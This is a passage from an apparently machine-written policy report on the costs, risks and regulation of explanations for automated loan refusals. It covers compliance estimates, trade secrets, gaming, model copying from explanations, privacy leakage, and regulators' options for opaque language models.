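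The accuracy gap has also narrowed where newer interpretable models can replace logistic regression. The remaining gap comes from real combinations of many facts. A lender can add these combinations to an interpretable model one by one, but each one makes the model harder to read. If the risk of default depended on hundreds of combinations, a model simple enough to describe briefly and completely would have to leave some of them out, which would make it less accurate.

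## What rationales cost in compliance work and disclosure

Cheaper computing will do little to reduce the time people spend getting information from the developer, drafting explanation letters, keeping records and dealing with applicants who dispute the result. Giving reasons also carries risks that don't appear in a compliance budget, because a letter that helps an honest applicant may also help a fraudster or a competitor.

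### The work behind a letter

For a lender that buys its scoring system, the work looks roughly like this:

| Task | How often it recurs |
|---|---|
| Get the information needed to explain outputs from the developer | once per system, and after each major update |
| Design the letter and the method that selects the reasons | once, and after each change to the model or the law |
| Fill in, check and send the letter | every refusal |
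| Store the application, the model version and the reasons | every decision |
| Confirm a person's identity and send the data used | every request |
| Correct data or have a human review the decision | every dispute |
| Test a random sample of letters | every year |

Negotiating with the developer and designing the letter cost about as much for ten refusals as for 30,000, so small deployers pay far more per decision. Storage costs little, because the application, reasoning and letter in the earlier price example come to about 5,300 tokens, and a year's 30,000 refusals would take up less than a gigabyte. Keeping old versions of the model working is harder than storing these records.

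Lenders say that handling consumers' requests for their data is the expensive part. The American Financial Services Association's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules* (2026), a submission from the consumer credit industry, argues that confirming someone's identity and sending them their data requires the staff who deal with fraud. The association has an interest in the outcome, but its claim is plausible because a channel that gives out financial data will attract thieves. It also objects to the August draft's requirement that most deployers send each notice in two ways. A lender that emails its letters would also have to post them, and the postage would cost far more than the half-cent of computing needed to write each one.

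### What the official estimates include

The most useful official figure comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces Regulation B for many nonbank lenders. In a Federal Register notice (2024), the FTC estimated the cost of adverse action notices separately from the regulation's other duties. FTC staff assumed that 530,762 firms each spend 45 minutes a year setting up and monitoring their procedures, and that each of 92.9 million notices takes 15 seconds. At an average wage of $48.90 an hour, this comes to $38.4 million a year, or 41 cents a notice. On the same assumptions, the invented lender would spend about $6,150 a year on its 30,000 refusals.

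The estimate covers only labour, excludes anything firms would do without the regulation, and is based on the staff's own judgement. Fifteen seconds is enough to send a letter that a computer has filled in, but not to check whether the reasons are true. If a person spent 15 minutes on each notice, the cost of handling them would rise from $19 million to $1.1 billion. A columnist in the trade publication Banking Exchange thought that another regulator's time estimates for the same rules were significantly too low, but admitted that the analysis was unscientific. Few others seem to have examined the estimates. According to a later notice in the Federal Register (2024), the FTC's request for comments drew eight responses, one supportive and seven about something else.

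California's estimates are much larger but cover much more. Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* that the first draft of the state's rules on automated decisions would cost each business $21,874 to $32,810 in the first year. They assumed that a software developer would spend four to six hours a day on compliance for 60 working days, at $91.14 an hour. The hours were their own judgement. Because they didn't know how many businesses the rules would affect, they averaged three scenarios, in which the rules applied to 25%, 50% or all of the 52,326 businesses covered by the state's privacy law, and arrived at a first-year total of $835 million. They expected each later year to cost 15–30% of that.

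These sums cover the duty to explain a decision on request, as well as opt-outs, notices before a system is used, and checks of some systems for discrimination. Behnke and colleagues gave no separate figure for the explanations. They thought explanations would cost less than opt-outs because businesses could adapt their existing notification systems, though this would still take significant time.

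California later narrowed the rules. The National Law Review reports that the state's privacy agency expected this to cut the cost of the provisions on automated decisions by 83%, which would reduce it from $835 million to about $142 million. The billions sometimes quoted cover a wider package that includes cybersecurity audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025) gives the package's ten-year cost as $4.835 billion, down from $9.725 billion. In the original assessment, automated decisions made up only about a quarter of the package's first-year cost. A California Privacy Protection Agency form puts a typical business's yearly reporting costs under the package at $20,431 and lists the annual ongoing costs as "Unknown".

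When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost a developer about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Deployers would spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. These estimates don't cover the right to an explanation in Article 86, because lawmakers added it later.

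### What companies and consumer groups claim

Colorado may have no estimate of what its rules will cost businesses. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, complains that the state has published no quantitative analysis. The Chamber wants weaker rules, but it is right that a state should estimate the cost of a requirement before imposing it.

The American Financial Services Association reports that one member company expected compliance with the draft rules for adverse employment decisions to take four to six months of work and cost over $200,000. The company makes only 10 to 15 such decisions a year, so the cost would be at least $13,000 per decision in the first year. The association does not name the company or break down the figure, and a firm with so few decisions could make them without the automated system. Spread over the invented lender's 30,000 refusals, the same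 $200,000 would come to less than $7 per refusal.

The association would prefer a standard notice stating that "an automated system was used" to score and evaluate the application, with details only for people who ask. The notice would cost almost nothing, but it would not tell applicants why they were refused.

SIFMA (2026), a trade association for securities firms, proposes letting businesses refuse human review of high-volume decisions, such as credit card denials, if the notice clearly states which criteria led to the decision. This suggests that its members consider giving clear reasons cheaper than conducting reviews. The proposal would hurt applicants whose notices are wrong, since they would lose the easiest way to have someone check.

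The Chamber worries more about feasibility than paperwork. In *Comment on Colorado ADMT* (Crenshaw 2026), it calls the August draft "an explainability mandate" that in practice bans any system that can't give reasons for individual decisions. It also warns that small businesses may give up AI tools or leave the Colorado market. The first claim is a fair reading of the draft. Whether the ban would do much harm depends on how much better the banned systems are than those still allowed, and for loans the difference in accuracy is often small.

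The consumer groups EPIC, Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay make the opposite case in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Consumer Federation of America* (2026). They argue that without specific disclosures, people have to prove both that a system was involved and how it affected them. They also say that a vague notice can be as useless as none, and that legislators have already weakened the Colorado law considerably to spare businesses. These groups have their own interest in stronger rules, but they identify a cost that the business estimates leave out. If a lender doesn't explain a refusal, the applicant has to spend time or pay legal fees to find out why, and most will probably give up.

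### When another company holds the evidence

A lender's decision to refuse a loan may depend on a credit agency's data, a software company's scoring system, a language model run by a third company and the lender's own cut-offs. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Piernot points out that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Companies commonly record an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, the prompt, any retrieved documents, the settings, the thresholds or any later processing of the output.

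Suppose the invented lender sends applications to a hosted language model, and the supplier replaces the model in June. If an applicant disputes a refusal from May, the lender can still read the old output, but it cannot rerun the application with a lower debt to see whether the debt affected the decision, because the old model is no longer available.

The two industry groups raise a similar problem with the data sources that Colorado would require deployers to name. The October draft is written as if deployers know their suppliers' own sources, but Crenshaw says tracing these may be impossible. The American Financial Services Association adds that confidentiality clauses cover many of the relationships involved. These clauses are a weak excuse because companies can negotiate different ones, though a small lender may have little power to do so.

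The association proposes making one deployer responsible for each decision and obliging suppliers to help it answer requests. That would spare applicants several conflicting letters. A rule would also need to require the supplier to record the exact version behind each output, warn customers before withdrawing that version, and either keep it available for as long as people can dispute decisions or rerun disputed cases itself. A supplier can set this up once for all its customers, while lenders acting alone would each have to repeat the work and might still fail.

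### Trade secrets and gaming

A lender may have spent years finding out which facts predict repayment. The American Financial Services Association warns that disclosing a model's inputs and outputs would give away this work, and that disclosing exact cut-offs would help applicants game the system. It doesn't estimate the losses. It prefers the federal duty to give specific principal reasons, so its objection is mainly to disclosing scores and thresholds. The EU's highest court has addressed the disclosure of formulas by letting an authority or court review information that may be withheld from the applicant.

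Thresholds are harder to keep secret, because applicants need them. If an applicant learns that the debt limit is €20,000 and repays €5,000 to meet it, they become more likely to repay the new loan, which is what the lender wants. An applicant who hides €5,000 of debt is gaming the system, because this only makes their record look better.

Lenders can reduce gaming by verifying the facts cited in their letters and relying less on facts that people can change without becoming better borrowers. In a field experiment in Kenya, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight paid people according to how an algorithm classified their mobile phone use, giving them a reason to change it. Decision rules that accounted for how easily people could alter each behaviour performed better than rules trained in the usual way. Gaming is probably less of a problem for ordinary loans than it was in the experiment, because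 phone habits are much easier to fake than a bank-verified debt.

A lender that suspects gaming can check its own records. If applicants reporting debts just under €20,000 become more common after it starts disclosing that limit, and they default more often than such applicants used to, some of them are probably hiding debt. A law can reasonably exempt fraud-detection signals from disclosure, because a letter explaining exactly why a payslip looked forged would mostly help other forgers.

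### Rebuilding the model from its explanations

A competitor could also try to reconstruct the model by collecting explanations. This is easiest when the model is a linear score and the letters give exact Shapley values. The value for fact j is its weight times the difference between the applicant and the baseline, so with letters to two applicants, A and B, the baseline cancels out:

$$w_j=\frac{\phi_j^{A}-\phi_j^{B}}{x_j^{A}-x_j^{B}}$$

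Here w is the weight, φ is the Shapley value and x is the applicant's figure. Suppose debt has a Shapley value of 3 points for someone who owes €25,000 and 1 point for someone who owes €15,000. The weight is then 2 points per €10,000. Someone could work out all the weights in a model with 20 facts from two letters, provided the two applicants differ on every fact. If they saw only total scores, they would need those of 21 applicants.

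Withholding reasons does not prevent this kind of copying. An applicant with a secure job and a good income could find the invented lender's debt limit to within €100 from yes-or-no answers alone. If the limit could be anywhere up to €50,000, this would take about nine applications, each halving the remaining range. In 2016 Tramèr and others used 1,150 queries to a commercial prediction service to copy a decision tree trained on German credit data. They used the service's predictions and confidence scores, not explanations.

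Explanations can make copying a model much faster, though. Milli and others showed in 2019 that explanations of how much the output changes when each input changes slightly can reveal a simple neural network. The number of queries needed did not grow with the number of inputs, and in their experiments it was orders of magnitude smaller than for attacks that used only predictions.

These attackers could send unlimited queries and got exact numbers back, whereas a refused applicant normally gets one letter, in words. An online tool that lets people try different figures is riskier, though it would otherwise be one of the most helpful things a lender could offer. The lender can require a login, limit the number of attempts and round the results. It can also leave exact attributions out of its letters. Applicants would probably lose little, since bars showing how much each skill mattered did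 not raise the success rate in the internship experiments.

### Information about other borrowers

Some explanations reveal information about the people whose records trained the model. If the invented lender's letter described a real customer it had accepted, with €10,000 of debt, 36 months in the job and an income of €3,500 a month, it would disclose a stranger's finances, and a neighbour might recognise the customer. Counterfactual explanations have the same problem when a program picks them from real records.

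Attributions can leak information less directly. In a 2021 study, Shokri, Strobel and Zick used explanations to guess whether a person's record had been in the training data. Explanations based on a network's internal gradients revealed more than those based on altered inputs, as in LIME. Explanations that included training examples posed the greatest risk, and the researchers could use them to recover parts of the dataset.

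A lender can avoid the worst privacy risks by never including another person's record in an explanation. It can instead report the threshold the applicant missed, or compare the applicant with the average of a large group. Adding random noise during training gives stronger protection but usually makes the model less accurate, and adding noise to an explanation can make it less faithful to the model.

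### Setting benefits against costs

In *Identifying the “Right” Level of Explanation in a Given Situation*, Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues propose a three-step method for deciding how much explanation to require. The first step is to establish who will read the explanation, what harm the system could do, which laws apply and whether the operator needs explanations for its own purposes. The second is to identify the available technical methods. The third is to choose the form and detail of the explanation so that its total benefit to society exceeds its cost.

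Requiring explanations can impose seven kinds of cost: design, lost accuracy, decision logs, trade secrets, gaming, slower innovation and reduced freedom in future decisions. Keeping decision logs can conflict with privacy law, which generally requires organisations to delete personal data as soon as possible. Reduced freedom is easy to overlook. Once a lender has told one person that the limit is €20,000, it will find it harder to refuse the next person at €18,000. Applicants might well see that as a benefit.

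Beaudouin and colleagues give no measurements, but the method works with rough figures. Suppose the invented lender spends $27,000 on setting up, about the middle of California's range, and spreads it over five years. Suppose also that 1,500 applicants a year dispute their refusals and each review takes half an hour at the FTC's average wage:

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Setting up | $5,400 |
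| Sending 30,000 notices, on the FTC's assumptions | $6,150 |
| Computing for the letters | $135 |
| Testing a random sample of 773 letters | $2,412 |
| Reviewing 1,500 disputes | $36,675 |
| Total | $50,772 |

This is about $1.70 per refusal, nearly three quarters of it for reviews. If correcting a mistaken refusal is worth $500 to the applicant and the lender together, the lender would have to correct 102 a year, or about 7% of the disputes, for the benefits to match the cost. With the $200,000 set-up cost that the lenders' association reported, it would have to correct 171, or about 11%. The $500 is a guess, and the calculation leaves out lost accuracy and trade secrets. It also leaves out applicants who use the letter to succeed next time and any discrimination that having to give reasons prevents.

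Researchers have measured very little of what is needed to replace these guesses. Behnke and colleagues did not quantify the benefits of California's rules on automated decisions, and the savings they calculated came from preventing cybercrime. Genest and Williams (2024), writing for the California Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, predicted a substantial net loss, but the total they disputed included no estimate of what explanations are worth.

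The closest evidence on errors comes from credit reports. In an FTC study published in 2012, 1,001 consumers reviewed their reports with researchers' help. About one in five got a credit agency to correct something, and about one in twenty moved to a better risk category. This suggests that errors are common enough to make checking worthwhile. But the participants had their full reports and expert help, so a refusal letter might lead to far fewer corrections, particularly since a list of data made errors harder to spot in the British regulator's experiment.

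There seem to be no comparable figures for disputes avoided. Clear reasons might persuade some people that a refusal was correct and show others that they have grounds to complain, so disputes could rise or fall. A lender could find out by sending full reasons to a random half of its refused applicants and the legal minimum to the rest, then comparing complaints, reversals, staff hours and later approvals in each group.

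## What regulators can do when no faithful rationale is available

Suppose the invented lender replaces its rule with a language model that reads the whole application, including letters and bank statements. The model refuses the applicant with €25,000 of debt and writes a sensible explanation, but the explanation fails the lender's tests for faithfulness. A regulator could forbid such models, or allow them only where their explanations pass a test. It could instead ask the lender to justify the refusal on lawful grounds, regardless of how the model reached it, or accept the lack of a faithful explanation if the lender adds other safeguards.

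### Forbidding models that nobody can explain

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that post hoc explanations "must be wrong" at least sometimes. If an explanation matched the model completely, a lender could use it to make decisions and discard the model. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of applicants is wrong for the other 10%, and applicants cannot tell which group they are in.

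An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well and still name the wrong factors. Rudin's example is software that predicts whether someone will be arrested again. Most such models use age and criminal history, which both correlate with race in the data. A simple model built to imitate one of them could therefore predict its outputs from race and report that a person is high-risk because they are Black, although the original model never received their race.

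Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, needs more than 130 facts about a person. Rudin reports that a three-line rule based on age, sex and past offences is about as accurate. The long form also makes mistakes more likely. If staff enter 1% of the facts wrongly, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, Rudin's statement for the US Senate, would apply the rule to at least bail and parole, home loans and many medical decisions, with exceptions for models that are always right and for results that people can easily check.

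In *Explainable AI Policy* (2024), published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, Witzel, Gonnet and Snider ask policymakers to define "no-go" zones for post hoc explanations. They would tolerate such explanations in lending, policing and health care only as a last resort, if at all. They also present an alternative called Fiins, from PolyML, the company all three work for. It picks out a few influential inputs, usually three to seven, before training. They consider any model built on so few inputs interpretable, but in the loan example, knowing which three facts matter does not tell the applicant which changes would help.

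Rudin's argument about accuracy is strongest against explanations meant to imitate the whole model. A lender's refusal letter can make a much narrower claim, such as "With your income and time in the job, we would have refused you even without any debt." That claim can be exactly true even when the model is a network with billions of weights, and the lender can check it by rerunning the application with the debt set to zero.

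The proposed ban also has a gap, because it applies only when an interpretable model performs equally well. In FinRegLab's comparison, boosted trees were slightly more accurate than logistic regression, so a lender choosing between them could keep the trees, and its customers would be no better informed. A workable ban would have to specify how much accuracy lenders must give up, and on which measure.

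Rudin replies that such gaps often disappear when people can see what a model is doing. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms on the same data varied by at most 1%. Interpreting the models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. Rudin also suggests a weaker rule that would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. This would cost a lender little and give the regulator evidence it otherwise lacks.

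Rudin accepts that generating language benefits from complex models, and a language model can find facts in a letter that no scorecard has an entry for. A ban could still allow the lender to use a language model to copy the debt, tenure and income from the documents into a form. The lender would then use the scorecard to make the decision, and the applicant could check the three figures against their own papers.

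### Accepting explanations that pass a test

A regulator could instead judge the explanation and leave the choice of model to the lender. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that an explanation can help a doctor understand how a system behaves even if it only approximates the model's reasoning. For loans, the regulator could require each letter to pass the rerun tests described earlier. Unlike a ban, this would give developers a reason to build better explanation methods.

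*The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'* doubts that the law should rely on the usual explanation methods. It argues that a legally required explanation should guide people's actions, reveal the actual reasons for the decision and support judgements such as blame, and that current methods do none of these. Rerunning the decision can help with the first two. Blame is harder, because a lender may truthfully write in a letter that its model penalises high debt without showing that anyone there considered whether this was fair.

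Tests still miss whatever the lender does not think to vary, and a lender could keep rewriting a letter until it passes. If the test misses 20% of false letters and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of five false letters will pass is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). A rule should therefore limit the number of attempts and specify what happens if they all fail. In that case, the model should not be allowed to refuse the applicant, and the lender should use a scorecard or have a member of staff decide instead.

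Suppose 10% of the lender's 30,000 refusals a year end this way and staff spend half an hour on each. At the average wage in the Federal Trade Commission's estimate, this would cost about $73,000, on top of the $93,600 for testing every letter. Those costs would give the lender a reason to choose a model whose decisions it can explain.

### Asking for a lawful justification

Neither approach helps if the lender wants to keep a model that it cannot explain. Górski proposes that the lender justify the decision with facts, legal provisions and an argument, without explaining how the model works. European data protection authorities have endorsed similar guidelines, under which an organisation reports which categories of data it used and why they are relevant, how it built any profile of the person, and how it used that profile in the decision. Górski compares a credit score to expert evidence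 in court. A Polish judge may nearly always follow the expert, but cannot justify a judgment merely by saying that an expert decided the matter.

The justification gives the applicant something to contest even when nobody understands the model and, unlike an attribution, makes the lender responsible for the decision. But it can clearly hide the real cause. Górski expects that language models could write "seemingly convincing" justifications, and is working on adding logical rules that express experts' knowledge of how the system works. Such rules could keep the justifications consistent with the lender's policy without linking them to what the language model did in a particular case.

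Suppose a model assesses 1,000 loan applicants with debts above €20,000, 500 from each of two districts. It refuses 450 from one district and 300 from the other. All 750 refusal letters can truthfully cite the debt, which is a lawful ground. But the 250 applicants who got loans also had debts above €20,000, and that fact cannot by itself explain why the refusal rate is 90% in one district and 60% in the other. The applicants may differ in other ways, but a regulator who read only the letters would not see the difference in refusal rates and would have no reason to investigate it.

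The regulator could require the lender to apply its stated grounds to every applicant. The lender would then have to refuse the other 250 too, or explain how they differ. If the regulator enforced this fully, the stated grounds would decide every case and the language model would have no influence. A justification is therefore trustworthy only to the extent that the lender follows it, and a lender that always follows a short list of grounds is using an interpretable model.

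A milder version would require the lender to report how often it accepts people to whom the reason it gave for a refusal also applies. Even then, a justification could add to, but not replace, the accurate account of the decision that European and American law already require.

### Allowing limited explainability with other safeguards

Financial supervisors already have rules for *model risk*, the danger that a firm makes bad decisions because a model is faulty or staff misuse it. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) examines how these rules apply to AI. The paper comes from the Financial Stability Institute, which is part of the Bank for International Settlements and works with financial supervisors around the world.

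Most of the rules do not mention explainability, but firms cannot follow them without it. Directors have to understand models well enough to challenge them. Developers have to document each model's theory, assumptions and logic, and independent staff have to check that the model is conceptually sound. A bank can do all this for a scorecard, but it cannot reliably trace a language model's output to particular inputs, the same input may produce different outputs, and the supplier may not reveal how it trained the model. In a 2024 British survey, half of the respondents had only a partial understanding of the AI they used, because it came from other companies.

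National rules differ on what a firm should do when a supplier keeps this information secret. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates requires firms to treat a purchased model as unfit for purpose if they do not fully understand it, while Japan's regulator accepts checks based on the best available information. Most rules also become stricter as a model becomes riskier and treat complexity as a risk, so explainability matters most for the models that lack it, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out.

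They want supervisors to set explainability standards based on the risk of each use, and to acknowledge openly that explainability may have to be traded off against performance. Developers might first have to justify a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones in a variety of scenarios. Supervisors could then grant a waiver to a model that falls somewhat short of the standard but performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. A ban on such models, they argue, could stop firms from managing risks better and improving their service to clients.

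A firm granted a waiver would have to frequently test whether the model's outputs are stable and repeatable, monitor them in use, and strengthen its data controls and human oversight. It would need automatic circuit breakers to stop the model in extreme situations. If errors could seriously harm the firm or its customers, the firm would also have to be ready to quickly stop using the model.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are more cautious about the models that banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. They suggest allowing complex models only for certain kinds of risk, or applying a stricter *output floor*, which limits how far a bank's own model can reduce the requirement. Suppose a bank's risk-weighted assets (a measure of its lending adjusted for risk) are €100 million under the standard method and €60 million under its own model. Basel III, the international standard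 for banks, sets the floor at 72.5% of the standard figure, so the bank must use €72.5 million. At a minimum capital ratio of 8%, it needs €5.8 million of capital instead of €4.8 million. A hypothetical floor of 85% would raise this to €6.8 million.

A floor limits the damage from a model that nobody understands, but it protects the bank's depositors, not its loan applicants. A comparable limit for lending would let the language model approve applicants the scorecard rejects, but never refuse applicants it accepts. Every refused applicant would then have failed the scorecard and could learn exactly why. They still would not know why the model made exceptions for others, so an auditor would have to check whether those exceptions favoured one ethnic group.

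The condition about better performance is also hard to verify in lending. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose that experts certify AI systems by testing their predictions against real outcomes instead of explaining them afterwards. That works well when the correct answer becomes known later, as it often does with a diagnosis. But a lender doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid unless it approves a random sample of those it would otherwise refuse. Even if a model is right 95% of the time, an applicant it wrongly refuses has no stated reason to dispute.

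Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would probably not grant the hypothetical lender a waiver. They limit waivers to models with a small explainability gap, expect higher standards for decisions that firms must explain to customers, and think language models' opacity may confine them to low-risk uses.

### Canadian and American guidance

Canada has kept explainability in its rules. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, which supervises banks and insurers, published its final guideline on model risk, E-23, in September 2025, to take effect on 1 May 2027. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, who had only the 2023 draft, highlight its expectation that those who validate a model ensure the relevant people can understand it. In an earlier report, the same office and the Global Risk Institute suggested that the level of explanation should depend on what needs explaining, who needs to know, how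 much the use matters and how complex the model is. The guideline covers how institutions control their models and does not give refused applicants a right to reasons.

American guidance has become weaker. In April 2026, three federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The new text sets no enforceable standards, and examiners will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes deterministic rules with no statistical or financial theory behind them. It would therefore cover neither the invented lender's original rule nor its language model.

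The bulletin also withdrew a 2021 handbook that included the question of whether a model's explainability was appropriate for its use. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving banks to work out many questions about AI themselves. The regulators planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI.

Examiners have other material to work from. The OCC (2026) has a separate framework for evaluating banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence", including in credit decisions. The framework covers human control, testing and documentation. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, has also published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. Banks must still give reasons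 under Regulation B.

### Human review as a substitute

If the model cannot provide reasons, a person may be able to. A loan officer who reads the application and independently decides to refuse it can give their own reasons. But an officer who starts from the model's refusal and looks for support may only be justifying a decision they do not understand.

The reviewer needs the file, enough time and the authority to change the result, and also needs to know what the model has already taken into account. COMPAS, for example, does not account for how serious the current crime is, so judges have to consider this themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know that COMPAS leaves it out.

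The same problem arises with loans. Suppose the model estimates a 30% risk of default, or odds of 3 to 7, and the reviewer finds a signed contract for a better job. If such contracts halve the odds of default, the risk falls to 3/17, or about 18%. But if the model already used the contract, the 30% includes its effect and the reviewer has counted it twice. The lender can check whether the contract affected the estimate by removing it from the application and running the model again.

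Supervisors have reason to doubt that human review will catch the model's mistakes. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list human oversight among the safeguards, but they also cite a warning from the Swiss regulator FINMA that people cannot critically assess results they cannot understand, explain or reproduce. They cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once. Górski recounts that officials in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal relied on opaque risk scores because the "computer said so", and that the scores contributed to discrimination against families. The experiments on over-reliance give little cause to expect better from a loan officer who cannot check the model's reasons.

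Reviewers would be more independent if they decided before seeing the model's output. The lender would have to mix in applications that the model had approved, since reviewers who received only refusals would know what the model had decided. Spending half an hour on each of the 30,000 refusals would cost about $734,000 a year, not counting the approved applications, compared with about $37,000 for reviewing 1,500 disputes. The lender would then have reasons from its own staff, but it would lose much of the saving that made the model attractive.

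### The same refusal under each approach

For the refused applicant, the four approaches would lead to different letters:

| Approach | What the lender must do | What the applicant learns | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid unexplainable models | let a scorecard decide, using the language model at most to extract the figures | both grounds for refusal, with the limits | the scorecard ignores useful facts in the documents |
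| Accept tested explanations | test the letter, and use a scorecard or a person if it fails | reasons that passed the test | the model reacted to something nobody varied |
| Require a justification | show that a lawful ground applies | a ground to dispute, perhaps only the debt | the model refused for another reason |
| Accept other safeguards | show better performance, monitor the model and provide review | how the system works in general and where to complain | the applicant has no reason to act on |

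Suppose the applicant cuts the debt to €20,000, reaches 12 months in the job and applies again, and the lender refuses again. If a scorecard made the first decision, the applicant can show that the lender has broken or changed its own rule. A tested letter is weaker evidence because the lender tested only some changes, but a second refusal would still call for an explanation. A lender that only has to justify its decisions can look for a new reason to refuse. If the lender relied on other safeguards, the first letter contained no specific claim that the applicant could hold the lender to.
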